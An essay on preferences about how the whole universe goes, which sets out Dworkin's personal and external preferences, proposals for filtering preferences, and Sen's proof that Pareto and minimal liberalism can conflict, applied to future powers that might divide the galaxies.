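# Preferences about how the whole universe goes, and why wealth does not satisfy them

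## Wants about one's own share and wants about everyone's

A preference about how the whole universe goes is a want about what happens everywhere, including in places the person will never visit. Someone may want no animal to suffer on any planet, one true faith to reach every inhabited world, or the distant galaxies to stay as they are. Moral and political philosophers have argued for decades about how much weight such wants deserve, and the economist Amartya Sen proved that they can clash with private rights. More recently, people who think about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed these wants because they expect AI to put enormous resources within somebody's reach.

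According to the *abundance argument*, which the engineer Eric Drexler has quantified, AI could bring so much growth that fighting over shares is hardly worth it. This raises the question of why the first holder of a very powerful AI system might decide more than who gets what.

### Personal and external preferences

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal from external preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). As BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises it, a *personal preference* is about what I do or get, and an *external preference* is about what other people do or get. A woman's preference about the colour of her own walls is personal, while her preference about which god the family next door should worship is external. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, mentions beliefs about other people's sexuality and private behaviour.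 Sen's readers call such wants "nosy", but the word doesn't quite suit all of them, since a wish that a stranger's child should have enough to eat is also external.

Some wants only look external. Suppose the woman dislikes the colour of her neighbour's house because she sees it from her kitchen. Her want is about her own view, and a tall hedge would satisfy it. If she would still mind the colour behind the hedge, she cares about the house itself. The same test works at any scale. A want is external if the person would still have it with the other party permanently out of sight.

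Dworkin later described *impersonal preferences*, which concern things other than anyone's life or situation, in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000). His example is a man called Charles, who hopes that somebody will discover life on Mars and that no distinctive species will ever die out. Charles takes no special pleasure in looking at animals, but he thinks the world goes worse when it loses a species. If somebody proposes a useful dam that would wipe out a small fish, the snail darter, Charles will want other people not to build it. An impersonal preference becomes an external one once someone else can act on the thing in question, and a technology that could reach other galaxies would let people act on almost anything.

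Most external preferences have a border. A villager who wants the village to keep its church may not care what they do in the next valley. A *universe-wide preference* is an external preference with no region exempt: it covers everything that happens anywhere. The wish that no suffering exist anywhere is the plainest case. (There is a narrower use of nearly the same phrase. In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, "universe-wide values" are those for which effects beyond our light cone, the region that anything we do can ever reach, would outweigh all others if they were large enough.)

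### Wanting more and more for oneself

A universe-wide want is easily confused with one that is merely very large. Some wants, such as those for food or a warm house, are *satiable*, meaning that more resources soon add almost nothing to their satisfaction. Others are *linear in resources*, meaning that each further unit adds as much value as the last. Philosophers often expect selfish wants to be satiable and moral ones to be linear. A commenter on the online essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* similarly expects his own selfish desires to be satisfied almost at once, leaving the rest of the cosmos for the welfare of other minds.

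But a selfish want can be coherent and still never be satisfied. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies how the transition to advanced AI might go, gives several examples. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000 years. Someone else might want to own galaxies the way other people collect coins, or want ever more shrines to his own image while knowing that they benefit nobody. Such wants bear on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's abundance argument in *Superintelligence*, that humanity's cosmic endowment leaves "plenty to go around". *Superintelligence 25*, a commentary on the book, points out that this is true under some plausible values, those on which more resources add less and less value, and false under others.

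Still, people can divide what the collector wants. Suppose there are ten galaxies and two collectors who each want all ten. They will haggle, and neither will ever have enough. But a collector who gets five galaxies has five galaxies' worth of what he wanted, whether his rival fills the other five with gardens or with scrap metal. They disagree only about amounts, and there is a lot to divide. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) uses an estimate of 100 billion to a trillion stars in the Milky Way and puts the number of galaxies in the same range. Even the low estimate gives about a dozen Milky Way stars for every person alive.

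Suppose one of the collectors is instead a person who thinks a certain practice is an abomination, and the other owner is fond of it. Giving each of them five galaxies no longer settles the matter. The first owner can keep the practice out of his own half, but it still goes on in the other half, and he objects to it wherever it happens. Making both halves bigger does not help him. A division cannot fully satisfy a want about the whole universe, because that want also covers the other party's share.

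How much this costs depends on what the other party does with their part and how big it is. Carl Shulman and Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies for a future with digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do:

- all resources go to humans;
- all resources go to the digital minds;
- the digital minds get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

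A total utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible across the whole universe, and so finds the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that from an ordinary human perspective it may also be 90% or more as desirable as the first, since 0.01% of such a future is still astronomical wealth. The third policy therefore nearly satisfies everyone, but only if the humans want nothing more than a good life for themselves. If they strongly disliked a universe full of digital minds, the 90% estimate would no longer hold, even though nobody's share had changed.

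The wish for a smaller, less crowded future can be either kind of want, and two people might vote for the same limit on population today for different reasons. One may want few neighbours because she likes quiet and space, perhaps a planet to herself. That is a personal preference, though an expensive one, and there are so many stars that she can probably have it while trillions of people live elsewhere. The other may find a clean and mostly empty universe more beautiful than one packed with happy people. He would mind the trillions even if he could never detect them, so having his own planet would not satisfy him.

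Some wants fall between these two kinds. Forethought's essay mentions people who might want more galaxy-sized art installations than their cosmic rival has. Economists call such goods *positional* because their value depends on how they compare with what others have. Dividing things up cannot satisfy two people who each want more than the other. But such a want is not about how the rival lives, and it would be satisfied if the rival gave up art.

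### Four forms of the universe-wide want

Baum and Owe use a thought experiment to get people to state what they want for the whole universe. Humans find a genie that will grant one wish. It can do anything the laws of physics allow, anywhere in the accessible cosmos, but it cannot reason about morality, so nobody can just ask it for whatever is good. What should humans wish for? The possible answers differ in structure as well as content, and the structure determines how much a rival's share of the universe is worth to the person wishing.

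**As much as possible of some good, anywhere.** Baum and Owe use the term *radical optimization* for rearranging things until they score as high as possible by some criterion, for example by turning a planet into one giant mind that thinks and feels well-being. Taken to its conclusion, this leads to what they call the Difficult Question, which asks whether something superior to humanity in every morally relevant respect should take its place if all humans would die in the process. *Replacement* is the view that it should. People who want as much of a good as possible value whatever amount of it exists in a rival's territory, and regret the rest of that territory as waste. People who want as little suffering as possible also care about the total everywhere, but for them a rival's territory can be worse than wasted, because it can add suffering.

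**A person may want as large a fraction of the world as possible to be run by their own standard.** Only the ratio matters to them. A believer, for example, may want most worship to go to the right god. If the universe turns out to hold twice as many worshippers but the split between faiths is the same, nothing has improved by that standard. In Forethought's essay, Annie and Bob agree that spiritual worship matters but disagree about which deity deserves it, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because nobody can worship two deities in one act. Forethought calls values *resource-compatible* if the same total resources can almost fully satisfy all of them. Someone who cares about bliss and someone who cares about wisdom could have resource-compatible values if they build a society whose members are both blissful and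 wise. Annie's and Bob's values are not resource-compatible, even though both of them value worship.

Some people want **a practice to happen nowhere**, so a single exception defeats the want. The wish that no suffering exist anywhere belongs here if its holder means "none", and in the first group if they would settle for "as little as possible". People are often vague about which they mean. Another example is what Baum and Owe call *cosmic preservation*, the view that Earth's civilization should not radically alter any part of the cosmos, including lifeless planets. It is much stronger than plain *preservation*, their name for the view that humans and other life on Earth should survive even if something better could replace them. Plain preservation needs only one small region, so the optimizers can have the rest with almost no loss to either side, whereas cosmic preservation leaves them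 nothing. Baum and Owe doubt cosmic preservation because it seems clearly good to turn dead planets into places like Earth, but they accept that its logic holds if one grants the premise.

**A good that others also want.** As in the first case, a person may want as much as possible of some good, whoever makes it, but here other people want it too. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) uses the researcher Paul Christiano's term *moral public good* for something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Poverty relief in distant countries is an example.

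*Moral public goods*, the post that Forethought builds on, describes a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does ten thousand times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. Giving a dollar to a peasant is therefore worth only a cent to a noble, so he keeps it. But a tax of one dollar on every noble sends a thousand dollars to the peasants, which is worth ten dollars to each noble, so nobles who would not give on their own will vote for the tax.

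Forethought gives a version of the example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values a thousandth as much, per galaxy, as their own simulations. Acting separately, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. With fewer than a thousand owners, switching would leave them all worse off.

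This is why the fourth form unites people. When a rival spends her galaxy on the shared good, everyone who wants that good gets more of what they want, and nobody has a reason to take the galaxy from her. People still disagree over who pays, since each owner would most like the others to switch to funding the shared good while he carries on as before. Forethought notes that governments have usually solved this problem with taxes, and finds it surprisingly hard to solve by voluntary contract.

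Preferences about the whole universe may unite people less than they seem to. Forethought allows that people's values may diverge until they share no goals, and that a widely shared goal could be a bad one, such as sadism. Even people who accept the same moral theory may want different things. *Convergence and Compromise* describes two people who both become classical utilitarians but would still have to agree on what well-being is and which sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently. If they don't, each will see the other's galaxies as nearly wasted, and they will again compete over how much of the universe is used in the way each prefers.

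### More than who gets what

Baum and Owe's genie grants one wish, so whoever makes it chooses for everybody. They claim only that humans may plausibly gain the ability to alter much of the accessible cosmos in the not too distant future, not that any real technology would be as powerful as the genie. An AI system that could do a fair part of what the genie does would let its first holder hand out wealth and also set rules about which minds anyone may create or what may happen in galaxies that nobody has reached yet. Such rules matter to people with only personal preferences when they affect those people's own lives, but for people with universe-wide preferences they are most of what is at stake.

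Such rules may also be hard to change later. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* claims that early choices this century might lock in values and institutions for a very long time. The rules need not come from a dictator. *Convergence and Compromise* raises the possibility that a majority bans things it does not especially value but a minority values highly. Gabriel asks, about AI in general, who has the right to choose the principles it follows. That question matters more if the choice binds everyone and lasts.

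Baum and Owe think disagreement over what to do with the cosmos could lead to violence, perhaps even large-scale war. They acknowledge that this is conjecture, since there has been no significant public debate on the matter yet, so nobody knows how deep the disagreement would go.

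## Should wants about other people's lives count?

People who want the whole universe to go their way can't all get it, so one response is to ask whether such wants deserve any weight. Liberal philosophers have mostly answered that these wants deserve little or none, but they have had more trouble explaining why.

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known denial that such wants should count in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He was answering people who treat conduct they dislike as an injury to themselves, such as a believer who complains that his neighbours hurt his feelings by worshipping in the wrong way. Mill thought that other people's offence at a person's opinion is not comparable to that person's own feeling for it, just as a thief's desire to take a purse is not comparable to the owner's desire to keep it. One of his examples is a country where most people are Muslims and want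 nobody there to eat pork. Mill doesn't dispute that their disgust is sincere, but he thinks the public has no business with what a person eats.

The purse makes this look easier than it is. A thief's desire counts for less because the purse already belongs to someone, and a person who thinks that worship is everybody's business won't accept that it belongs to the worshipper. Mill is on firmer ground about where the opposite view leads. In 1979 a British committee on obscenity, with the philosopher Bernard Williams in the chair, reported that if distress at the mere thought of an act could justify stopping it, nobody would have any substantive liberty left. (Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), quotes the passage.)

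Brian Barry gave a different reason in *Political Argument* (1965). He separated privately-oriented wants, which concern the person who has them and perhaps his family, from publicly-oriented wants, which concern what should happen to some wider group. A man who thinks the town ought to spend more on its poor is offering an opinion about what is fair. An official who works out what is fair by adding up wants would have to count this opinion as if it were a taste for poor relief. Barry later called such a utilitarian "rather eccentric", as Chang (2000) notes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Treating the opinion as a taste also misrepresents the man, since he thinks he is right and would think so even if nobody agreed with him.

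### Dworkin's swimmers

Dworkin turned this unease into an argument about equality in *Taking Rights Seriously*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Governments often justify a policy on the ground that it satisfies more preferences, or stronger ones, than any alternative would.
2. People find this justification attractive because it treats everyone as an equal. Each person's wants go on the same scales, and only their strength matters.
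3. But people have external preferences as well as personal ones. A white applicant to a law school may favour segregation because it improves his chances, or because he despises black people, or for both reasons.
4. If officials count the external preferences, what a person gets depends partly on how much other people like or respect him. That is no longer equal treatment.
5. Elections can't separate the two kinds, because a ballot shows only which way somebody voted. So a society needs rights that put some decisions beyond the majority's reach, namely those that external preferences would probably settle.

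Dworkin imagines a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. He gives no figures, so these are invented. Forty people want the pool because they swim, and 50 want the theatre because they enjoy plays. Another 15 neither swim nor go to plays, but they admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. The pool wins by 55 to 50 if the town counts everyone, but the theatre wins by 50 to 40 if it leaves out the admirers. The result would be the same if the 15 cared nothing for swimmers but thought theatres were immoral. Dworkin called counting the admirers' preferences a form of double counting, since each swimmer benefits from his own preference and also from that of somebody who enjoys his success.

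H. L. A. Hart, the leading English legal philosopher of the time, objected in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979) that nobody in such a case counts twice. He is right about the arithmetic, since the 55 to 50 result includes each of the invented town's 105 people once. The other result leaves out 15 people, who could reasonably complain that the town has undercounted them. Chang thinks the phrase "double counting" begs the question, because it fits only if one has already decided that the admirers' wants shouldn't count.

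Dworkin gave up the phrase but kept the argument. He wrote in 1981 that the phrase had been meant to summarise his case, and he distinguished votes from preferences. Someone who uses his only vote to support Sarah's success has no vote left, and would have a grievance if officials threw it away. But someone who reports an extra preference to the "utilitarian computer" gives up nothing, because his other preferences weigh as much as before, and his influence over the whole calculation grows.

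A street of ten houses (also invented) shows what he means. Every owner has a wish about the colour of his own front door, and two of the owners also agree on colours for the other eight doors and want them just as strongly. Those two outvote the owner of each of the eight doors, and nobody opposes them on their own doors. No wish has counted twice on any door, which is Hart's point, but two people have chosen all ten colours. A person with a universe-wide preference has a wish about every door there is. Whether that is unfair still depends on whether a wish about a neighbour's door should count, so Dworkin needed some other reason for excluding it.

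### Sarah and the Nazi

His other reason concerns what such wants are about. A constitution that counted Sarah's preferences double would not treat people equally. Suppose instead that the constitution is neutral, but many people love Sarah and strongly want her preferences to count double. If officials try to satisfy that want along with all the others, Sarah again ends up with much more than she otherwise would. Dworkin says this defeats the constitution's equality as surely as writing the rule about Sarah into it would.

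A utilitarian can reply that he doesn't accept the Sarah lovers' theory that she matters more. He only takes account of the fact that they believe it and will be disappointed. Dworkin answers with the harder case of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. A utilitarian can be neutral between someone who likes poetry and someone who likes push-pin, a children's game, because utilitarianism takes no position on which of them should get his way. He can't be neutral about the Nazi's theory of justice, because he believes everyone's preferences weigh the same, which means that the Nazi's theory is false and officials should oppose it. Officials can't have a duty to defeat that theory and also a duty to work as hard to satisfy its believers as to satisfy anyone else.

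Dworkin calls this a contradiction, which seems too strong. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) points out that if the Nazi's preference were counted and won, it would win on utilitarian grounds, which would undercut the Nazi's claim that his theory is the true one. Chang agrees that a utilitarian can think a theory false, argue against it in public, and still feel obliged to count the wants of the people who believe it. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take roughly this line. They reject fairness as a separate standard for judging laws, but would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste. Chang objects that such a utilitarian becomes partly a "political pollster" who would make some people's lives worse to please others whose views he thinks are mistaken, because those views are popular.

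The step in Dworkin's argument that does hold depends on why one counts preferences at all. Some people count them because they think everyone has an equal claim to live as he chooses. That reason doesn't support counting the Nazi's wish about Jews, which isn't about how he himself will live, so they should leave it out. Others think a satisfied preference is good wherever it occurs, and Dworkin's argument gives them no reason to leave anything out. In *The Interpretation of Maximizing Utilitarianism*, Riley (2008) holds that utilitarians who treat all satisfaction as being of one kind can't consistently exclude external preferences.

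Hart also thought Dworkin had misread what it means to be outvoted. When a majority forbids something, the minority learns only that it was too small, which needn't imply that its members are inferior. Dworkin replied that this depends on why the ban passed. If it passed because of the danger of crime, the minority loses out for the sake of other people's safety, which is regrettable but not an insult. If it would have failed without the majority's disgust, the minority suffers because others find its way of life disgusting.

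Another of Hart's objections is stronger when applied to universe-wide wants. If banning one religion is wrong because it treats people unequally, then a tyrant could apparently put things right by banning all religions. Hart thinks this is absurd, since the tyrant has made matters worse. Dworkin answers that Hart is relying on a theory of rights as protections for certain permanent human interests, and that such a theory would have trouble explaining why anyone has a right to dirty books. This may be so, but it does not resolve the tyrant example. A universe-wide want can also easily lead to a rule that falls on everyone alike, for instance that nobody may alter a lifeless planet. Someone who objects to that rule will probably have to say that what it forbids is important. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach was closer to this. As *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* notes, he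 excluded moralistic preferences because laws that enforce them take away people's autonomy.

### Voting for what one thinks is right

Dworkin's screen seems to rule out far too much. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, observes that almost every law in a large democracy passes because of external preferences. Dworkin defended minimum-wage laws on the ground that external preferences were unlikely to be behind them. Regan thinks this is plainly false, since such laws usually need the support of people who will never earn the minimum wage but think it is fairer to have one. He also doubts that the screen explains why free speech is worth protecting. He suspects that most people who value free speech would say that speaking one's mind is especially important, rather than that laws against it tend to pass for bad reasons.

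Dworkin eventually gave a good answer to the part about voting, in response to a case of Hart's. Parliament legalised homosexual acts in England in 1967, and Hart thought the disinterested views of liberal heterosexuals had tipped the balance. The question is whether counting those views wronged anybody. Dworkin says that citizens should vote for what they think is just, and that otherwise a democracy could never vote for foreign aid or for conservation on behalf of later generations. But he rejects treating the number of people who hold a conviction as a reason in its favour. The liberals of the 1960s argued that the law was unjust, not that Parliament should change it because they wanted it changed, and their case would have been just as strong if very few heterosexuals had agreed.

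Dworkin would let anyone argue that the distant galaxies should stay as they are. The person would have to show that leaving them alone is better or fairer, and couldn't add that he and his friends would be upset otherwise. That seems to me the right rule for arguments, but it makes the screen much harder to apply, because voters don't have to give their reasons.

Even honest voters may not know what their reasons are. Dworkin considers people who object to pornographic posters on the way to the grocer's. Some of them may just have a taste about their surroundings, like someone who enjoys pink sunsets but not pink houses in a smart part of London. Others want to protect their own attitude to sex, or their children's. But he suspects that most of them also mind being reminded of what their neighbours are like and "what their neighbors are getting away with". He doubts that anyone could separate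 these motives, even with unlimited information, because the words people use to describe motives aren't precise enough. This is a problem for any test that asks whether a person would still object if the thing were out of sight, because many people couldn't say.

His solution is to let officials with mixed motives restrict a practice if the restriction does the people who want to engage in it no serious harm, even as they see it. He would let a town confine pornography shops to certain districts, for example, if customers had to travel only about as far as they would for diamonds or second-hand books. A rule that forbids a practice on every planet will usually fail this test, because the people who care about it would have nowhere left to go.

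### Laundering preferences

Most of the other proposals start from cases in which simply adding up satisfaction gives a monstrous answer. Williams imagined a small minority whose presence a prejudiced majority finds very disagreeable, so that removing it might raise total satisfaction. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic, because no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh what the Jews suffered. Chang answers that intensity doesn't matter, because one can always raise the number of Nazis in the example. John Harsanyi, an economist and himself a utilitarian, drew the same conclusion.

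Suppose that expelling a family reduces its members' total welfare by 10,000 units and raises the welfare of each member of the majority by one unit. The expulsion then increases total welfare once the majority passes 10,000 people. If officials count hostile wants at only a hundredth of their strength, the threshold rises to a million people, but a large enough majority still outweighs the family's loss. Chang therefore thinks a liberal theory should exclude such wants completely rather than discount them. Hare's reply also gets weaker as populations grow, because a threshold that looks unrealistic in one country might not look so in a future with trillions of people who each mind a little.

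**Harsanyi's filter.** Harsanyi built his measure of social welfare from what he called *personal preferences*. He used the term more broadly than Dworkin did, to include people's affection for their family and friends. He excluded moral convictions, sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, people's duties to one another come from general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another. Harsanyi held that the sadist still belongs to the moral community, but that the hostile part of his personality "has no claim for a hearing". He later endorsed Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences, including affectionate ones. According to Riley, Hare struggled with the question and remained reluctant.

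**Goodin's filter.** The political theorist Robert Goodin proposed "input filters" that exclude certain kinds of desire before anyone adds them up, a practice he called *laundering preferences*. A filter is hard to justify without imposing one's own morality on the people whose wants one claims to respect. According to Chang, Goodin answers that deciding to settle things by adding up preferences already commits one to a view about which preferences can count. For example, people who add up wants out of respect for persons can refuse to count a want that denies this respect to somebody.

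**Chang's filter.** Chang, a law professor, wanted a measure that economists could use to compare laws. Economists usually treat social welfare as depending only on how satisfied each person is. Chang quotes an example from Amartya Sen that shows what this leaves out. In one outcome, the government gives a poor person some of another person's money. In the other, it lets the poor person torture that person for pleasure. If each of them is as satisfied in the first outcome as in the second, a measure based only on satisfaction must rank the outcomes as equally good.

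Chang's measure therefore excludes satisfaction from external preferences. It still judges laws by their results, so he calls it a liberal form of consequentialism. He gives priority to the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. Fairness then applies only where people's wishes conflict and somebody wants to invoke it. He hopes this will avoid the conflict Sen proved can arise between private rights and unanimous wishes.

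### Must kind wants go too?

It is easy to agree that malice shouldn't count, but harder to see why a wish for other people's happiness shouldn't count either. Dworkin's principle seems to exclude both, since it rules out the preferences of the swimmers' admirers, who bore nobody any ill will.

Kindness can be partial, as when a white man takes pleasure in the success of black people but more pleasure in the success of whites. Dworkin's argument about the Nazi doesn't apply here, because it concerned rival theories of justice and this preference comes from affection. Chang still excludes this preference, because an observer committed to equal concern for everyone would give no weight to a want that rests on unequal concern. If such wants counted, nepotism and tribal loyalty would influence public policy.

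When people care equally about everyone else, counting their kindness either changes nothing or perversely favors the selfish. Suppose two of three people care about each of the others a tenth as much as about themselves, while the third is selfish. If officials add up all these wants, each kind person's welfare gets a weight of 1.1, because one other person cares about him. The selfish person's welfare gets 1.2, because two people care about him. If all three were equally kind, everyone would have a weight of 1.2, and the ranking of outcomes would be the same as if officials had ignored the kindness. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whom Chang cites, also thinks concern for others' welfare leads to multiple counting.

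Leaving kind wants out of the sum need not hurt the people they are about. A starving peasant's own wish for food still counts in full, whether or not a nobleman pities him. The exclusion matters for wants about things that have no wants of their own. A strict filter gives no weight to the hope about species held by Dworkin's Charles, or to a person's wish that lifeless planets be left alone. Animals are an intermediate case. If officials count animal suffering directly, they can ignore what people feel about it. If they count only human preferences, filtering out external wants removes the only way an animal's pain could affect the calculation.

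Chang also thinks Dworkin excluded too much. Some people's wants for themselves come from their moral views. An ascetic lives on little so that others can have more, and an environmentalist likes to spend Saturday mornings recycling. Dworkin wrote that even a wish of the ascetic's kind is "parasitic upon external preferences" and shouldn't count. Chang points out that a planner would then have to treat the ascetic's frugality as a distortion and look for cheap ways to make him consume more. Kaplow and Shavell give a similar example of an opera singer who wouldn't perform for the fee alone but does so because she enjoys pleasing an audience. Excluding that pleasure would imply that she shouldn't sing. Chang's version counts a person's wants about his own life even when they come from his moral views, and excludes only his wants about other people's lives.

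### Does the holder gain anything?

A simpler reason to leave external wants out may be that satisfying them often does their holders no good. In an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man meets a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wants the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but the two never meet again and the man never hears of it. If a person's life goes better whenever any of his desires comes true, the recovery made the man's life better. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers what he calls the Success Theory, on which only desires about one's own life affect how well it goes.

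If that is correct, an official who cares about welfare doesn't need to filter out a want like the man's, because satisfying it wouldn't add to his welfare. Some external wants would still count. A woman who has spent forty years trying to end a cruel custom has made that goal part of her own life, and her life arguably goes worse if she fails. But most of what a universe-wide want covers can't make its holder's life a success or a failure.

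People do suffer when they learn what others are doing, as a defender of external wants might point out, and this suffering is as much their own as a toothache. The obscenity committee declined to count it in order to protect liberty, not because it found that the suffering had no effect on welfare. Chang notices a related weakness in Dworkin's original distinction between personal and external preferences, which refers to a person's own enjoyment of goods without saying what a good is. If the satisfaction of knowing that nobody goes to the theatre is a good, then the wish to close every theatre is a personal preference. Chang suggests that to keep the two kinds apart, Dworkin must mean something narrower by "goods", perhaps only what a person experiences through the senses.

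Parfit's example is about how well a life goes, not what motivates people. In Parfit's view, the man gains nothing from the stranger's recovery, but he still wanted it and might have paid for it.

### Nobody to do the counting

All these proposals advise someone who collects other people's wants and then decides. Dworkin addresses judges and legislators, and Harsanyi and Chang address whoever measures social welfare. Goodin makes this explicit in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995). He defends utilitarianism as a guide for public officials but thinks it has much less to offer individuals running their own lives.

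The advice changes what the official does, but not what anyone wants. If the town ignores the swimmers' 15 admirers and builds a theatre, they will still want a pool, and they can raise money for one or stand for the council. Someone who thinks the theatre immoral may picket it. When the two sides have no authority above them, as with two states or two companies that each hope to be first with some powerful technology, nobody can decide which wants count. Each side will act on whatever wants it has, including those a fair judge would exclude.

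People can apply the filter to themselves. Dworkin imagines the reformers of the 1960s telling their fellow citizens that many people, including some of the reformers, find homosexuality troubling, but that it would still be wrong to treat this feeling as a reason for a criminal law. A person can accept this argument and keep the feeling. But the argument works only on people who already care more about treating others as equals than about the practice they object to. It doesn't work on the Nazi, or on a believer who thinks that souls are at stake on every inhabited world.

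Dworkin also allows an exception to his own argument. If people who prefer different political theories used utilitarianism merely as a method for choosing a constitution, the Nazi's preference would get the same weight as anyone else's, and he says there would be no contradiction in this. His case for excluding that preference applies only once a society has adopted equality as its theory of justice, which rivals competing to write the first rules for everyone have not yet done.

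## Sen's proof that private rights and unanimous wishes can clash

Chang would keep nosy wants out of public decisions and still follow the Pareto principle. Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that a society can't always follow unanimous wishes and also guarantee just two people one private decision each. The Pareto principle can therefore conflict with private rights, even though nobody is on the losing side of a unanimous wish.

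Sen began with a common complaint about majority rule. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, even if most people want your walls white. The same goes for whether you sleep on your back or your belly, however "nosey" the majority is. Sen stated a very weak version of this idea and worked out its consequences.

He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of outcomes and produce one ranking for society. An outcome is a full description of how things stand for everybody, so "pink walls" isn't an outcome, but "pink walls, and everything else as it is now" is one. He put three conditions on such a rule, which Geist (2009) states formally in a lecture also called *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*:

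- Any preferences are allowed. The rule has to produce an answer whatever rankings people have.
- The rule follows the Pareto principle. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, society ranks it higher.
- The rule respects *minimal liberalism*. At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of outcomes, so society ranks that pair the way the person does.

Sen also needed society's ranking to be usable, meaning only that every finite list of outcomes includes at least one that no other on the list beats. Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about voting assumes that if society ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C, and that a third option never affects how society ranks two others. Sen's proof uses neither assumption.

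### The proof

Suppose person 1 has the final say between outcomes x and y, and person 2 has the final say between z and w. The rule must work for any preferences, so it must work for these, listed from best to worst:

| | Best | | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | w | x | y | z |
| Person 2 | y | z | w | x |

1. Person 1 prefers x to y, and the choice is his, so society ranks x above y.
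2. Both people prefer y to z, so society ranks y above z.
3. Person 2 prefers z to w, and the choice is hers, so society ranks z above w.
4. Both people prefer w to x, so society ranks w above x.

So x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x. Every outcome loses to another, so society has no best outcome. Any rule that meets the three conditions fails for these preferences, which means no such rule exists.

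The two pairs can share outcomes. If w and x are the same outcome, step 4 is unnecessary and the other three steps still form a cycle. If both people have the final say over the same pair, any disagreement about it creates a conflict. Geist points out that a weaker right is enough, one that binds society when person 1 prefers x to y but not when he prefers y to x.

### Prude, Lewd and one book

Sen's own example is about *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the D. H. Lawrence novel that an English jury cleared of obscenity in 1960. There is one copy and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would most enjoy Prude having to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he would consider a waste.

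A liberal society lets Prude decide whether he reads a book or nobody does. He prefers that nobody does, so society ranks nobody reading above Prude reading. It gives Lewd the same choice about his own reading, and he prefers to read, so it ranks Lewd reading above nobody reading. But both men would rather have Prude read the book than Lewd, so the Pareto principle ranks Prude reading above Lewd reading, and the ranking is circular. Every choice therefore breaks one of society's conditions. If nobody reads, society has overruled Lewd about his own reading, and if Prude reads, it has overruled Prude about his. If Lewd reads, it has gone against the preference both men share.

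That agreement causes the conflict. Each man would give up what he wants for himself to get his way about the other. Prude would read a book he hates, and Lewd would go without a book he would enjoy. If neither cared what the other read, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and both would be content. The conflict would disappear even if only one of them stopped caring, because they would no longer agree that Prude should read the book instead of Lewd.

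These wants may not come only from nosiness, though. Geist suggests that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. If so, part of what Prude wants is his own safety, and no ranking of outcomes could show which part.

### Half the galaxies each

The same thing can happen to owners on any scale. Imagine two powers, the Wardens and the Makers, that each control half of the reachable galaxies. Neither can invade the other, and both have more wealth than their citizens know how to use. They disagree about whether to create digital minds.

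The Wardens think it is wrong to create digital minds. But if somebody is going to create them, the Wardens would rather do it themselves, under strict rules, because they expect the Makers to be careless about how the minds live. The Makers think a universe without digital minds would be a terrible waste. They also admit that the Wardens, because of their scruples, would treat the minds better, so they would rather have the minds live in the Wardens' half than in their own.

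| | Best | | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |
| Wardens | no digital minds | minds in the Wardens' half | minds in the Makers' half |
| Makers | minds in the Wardens' half | minds in the Makers' half | no digital minds |

Each power decides what happens in its own half. The Wardens therefore keep theirs empty of digital minds and the Makers fill theirs, although both would prefer the minds to live in the Wardens' half instead. Neither power has invaded the other or broken a promise. The fourth possibility, minds in both halves, doesn't help because the Wardens would use their right to refuse.

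If each power had a thousand times as many galaxies, the circle would still be there as long as the rankings stayed the same, because the proof uses only the order in which people rank outcomes. A proof can't settle whether people's rankings do stay the same as they get richer.

Sen's theorem is about whether a rule can always produce a consistent ranking for society. It doesn't model threats or bargaining, or predict what people do when the ranking fails, so it doesn't imply that the Wardens and the Makers will fight.

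Two groups can quarrel even when society's ranking has no circle. Suppose the Wardens want no digital minds anywhere and the Makers want them everywhere, but each side cares most about its own half. The Makers fill their half, the Wardens keep theirs empty, and there is no other outcome that both would prefer. Society's ranking has no circle, yet the Wardens may hate what happens across the border enough to start a war. In the original example, which does have a circle, both sides would gain from the same change, so they have a reason to talk.

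For rivalry between rich powers, the theorem implies only that secure borders are not always enough to get the owners an outcome they all prefer.

### Living with the circle, or changing the preferences

Society may not need to rank the options, only to choose from those available. Geist tries this. Society could choose Prude as the reader if the options are Prude and Lewd, Lewd if they are Lewd and nobody, nobody if they are nobody and Prude, and Prude if all three are available. But then society would make Prude read the book when Lewd reading it is also an option, and not when it isn't. If Sen's conditions are rewritten to govern the choice from all three, they rule out every option.

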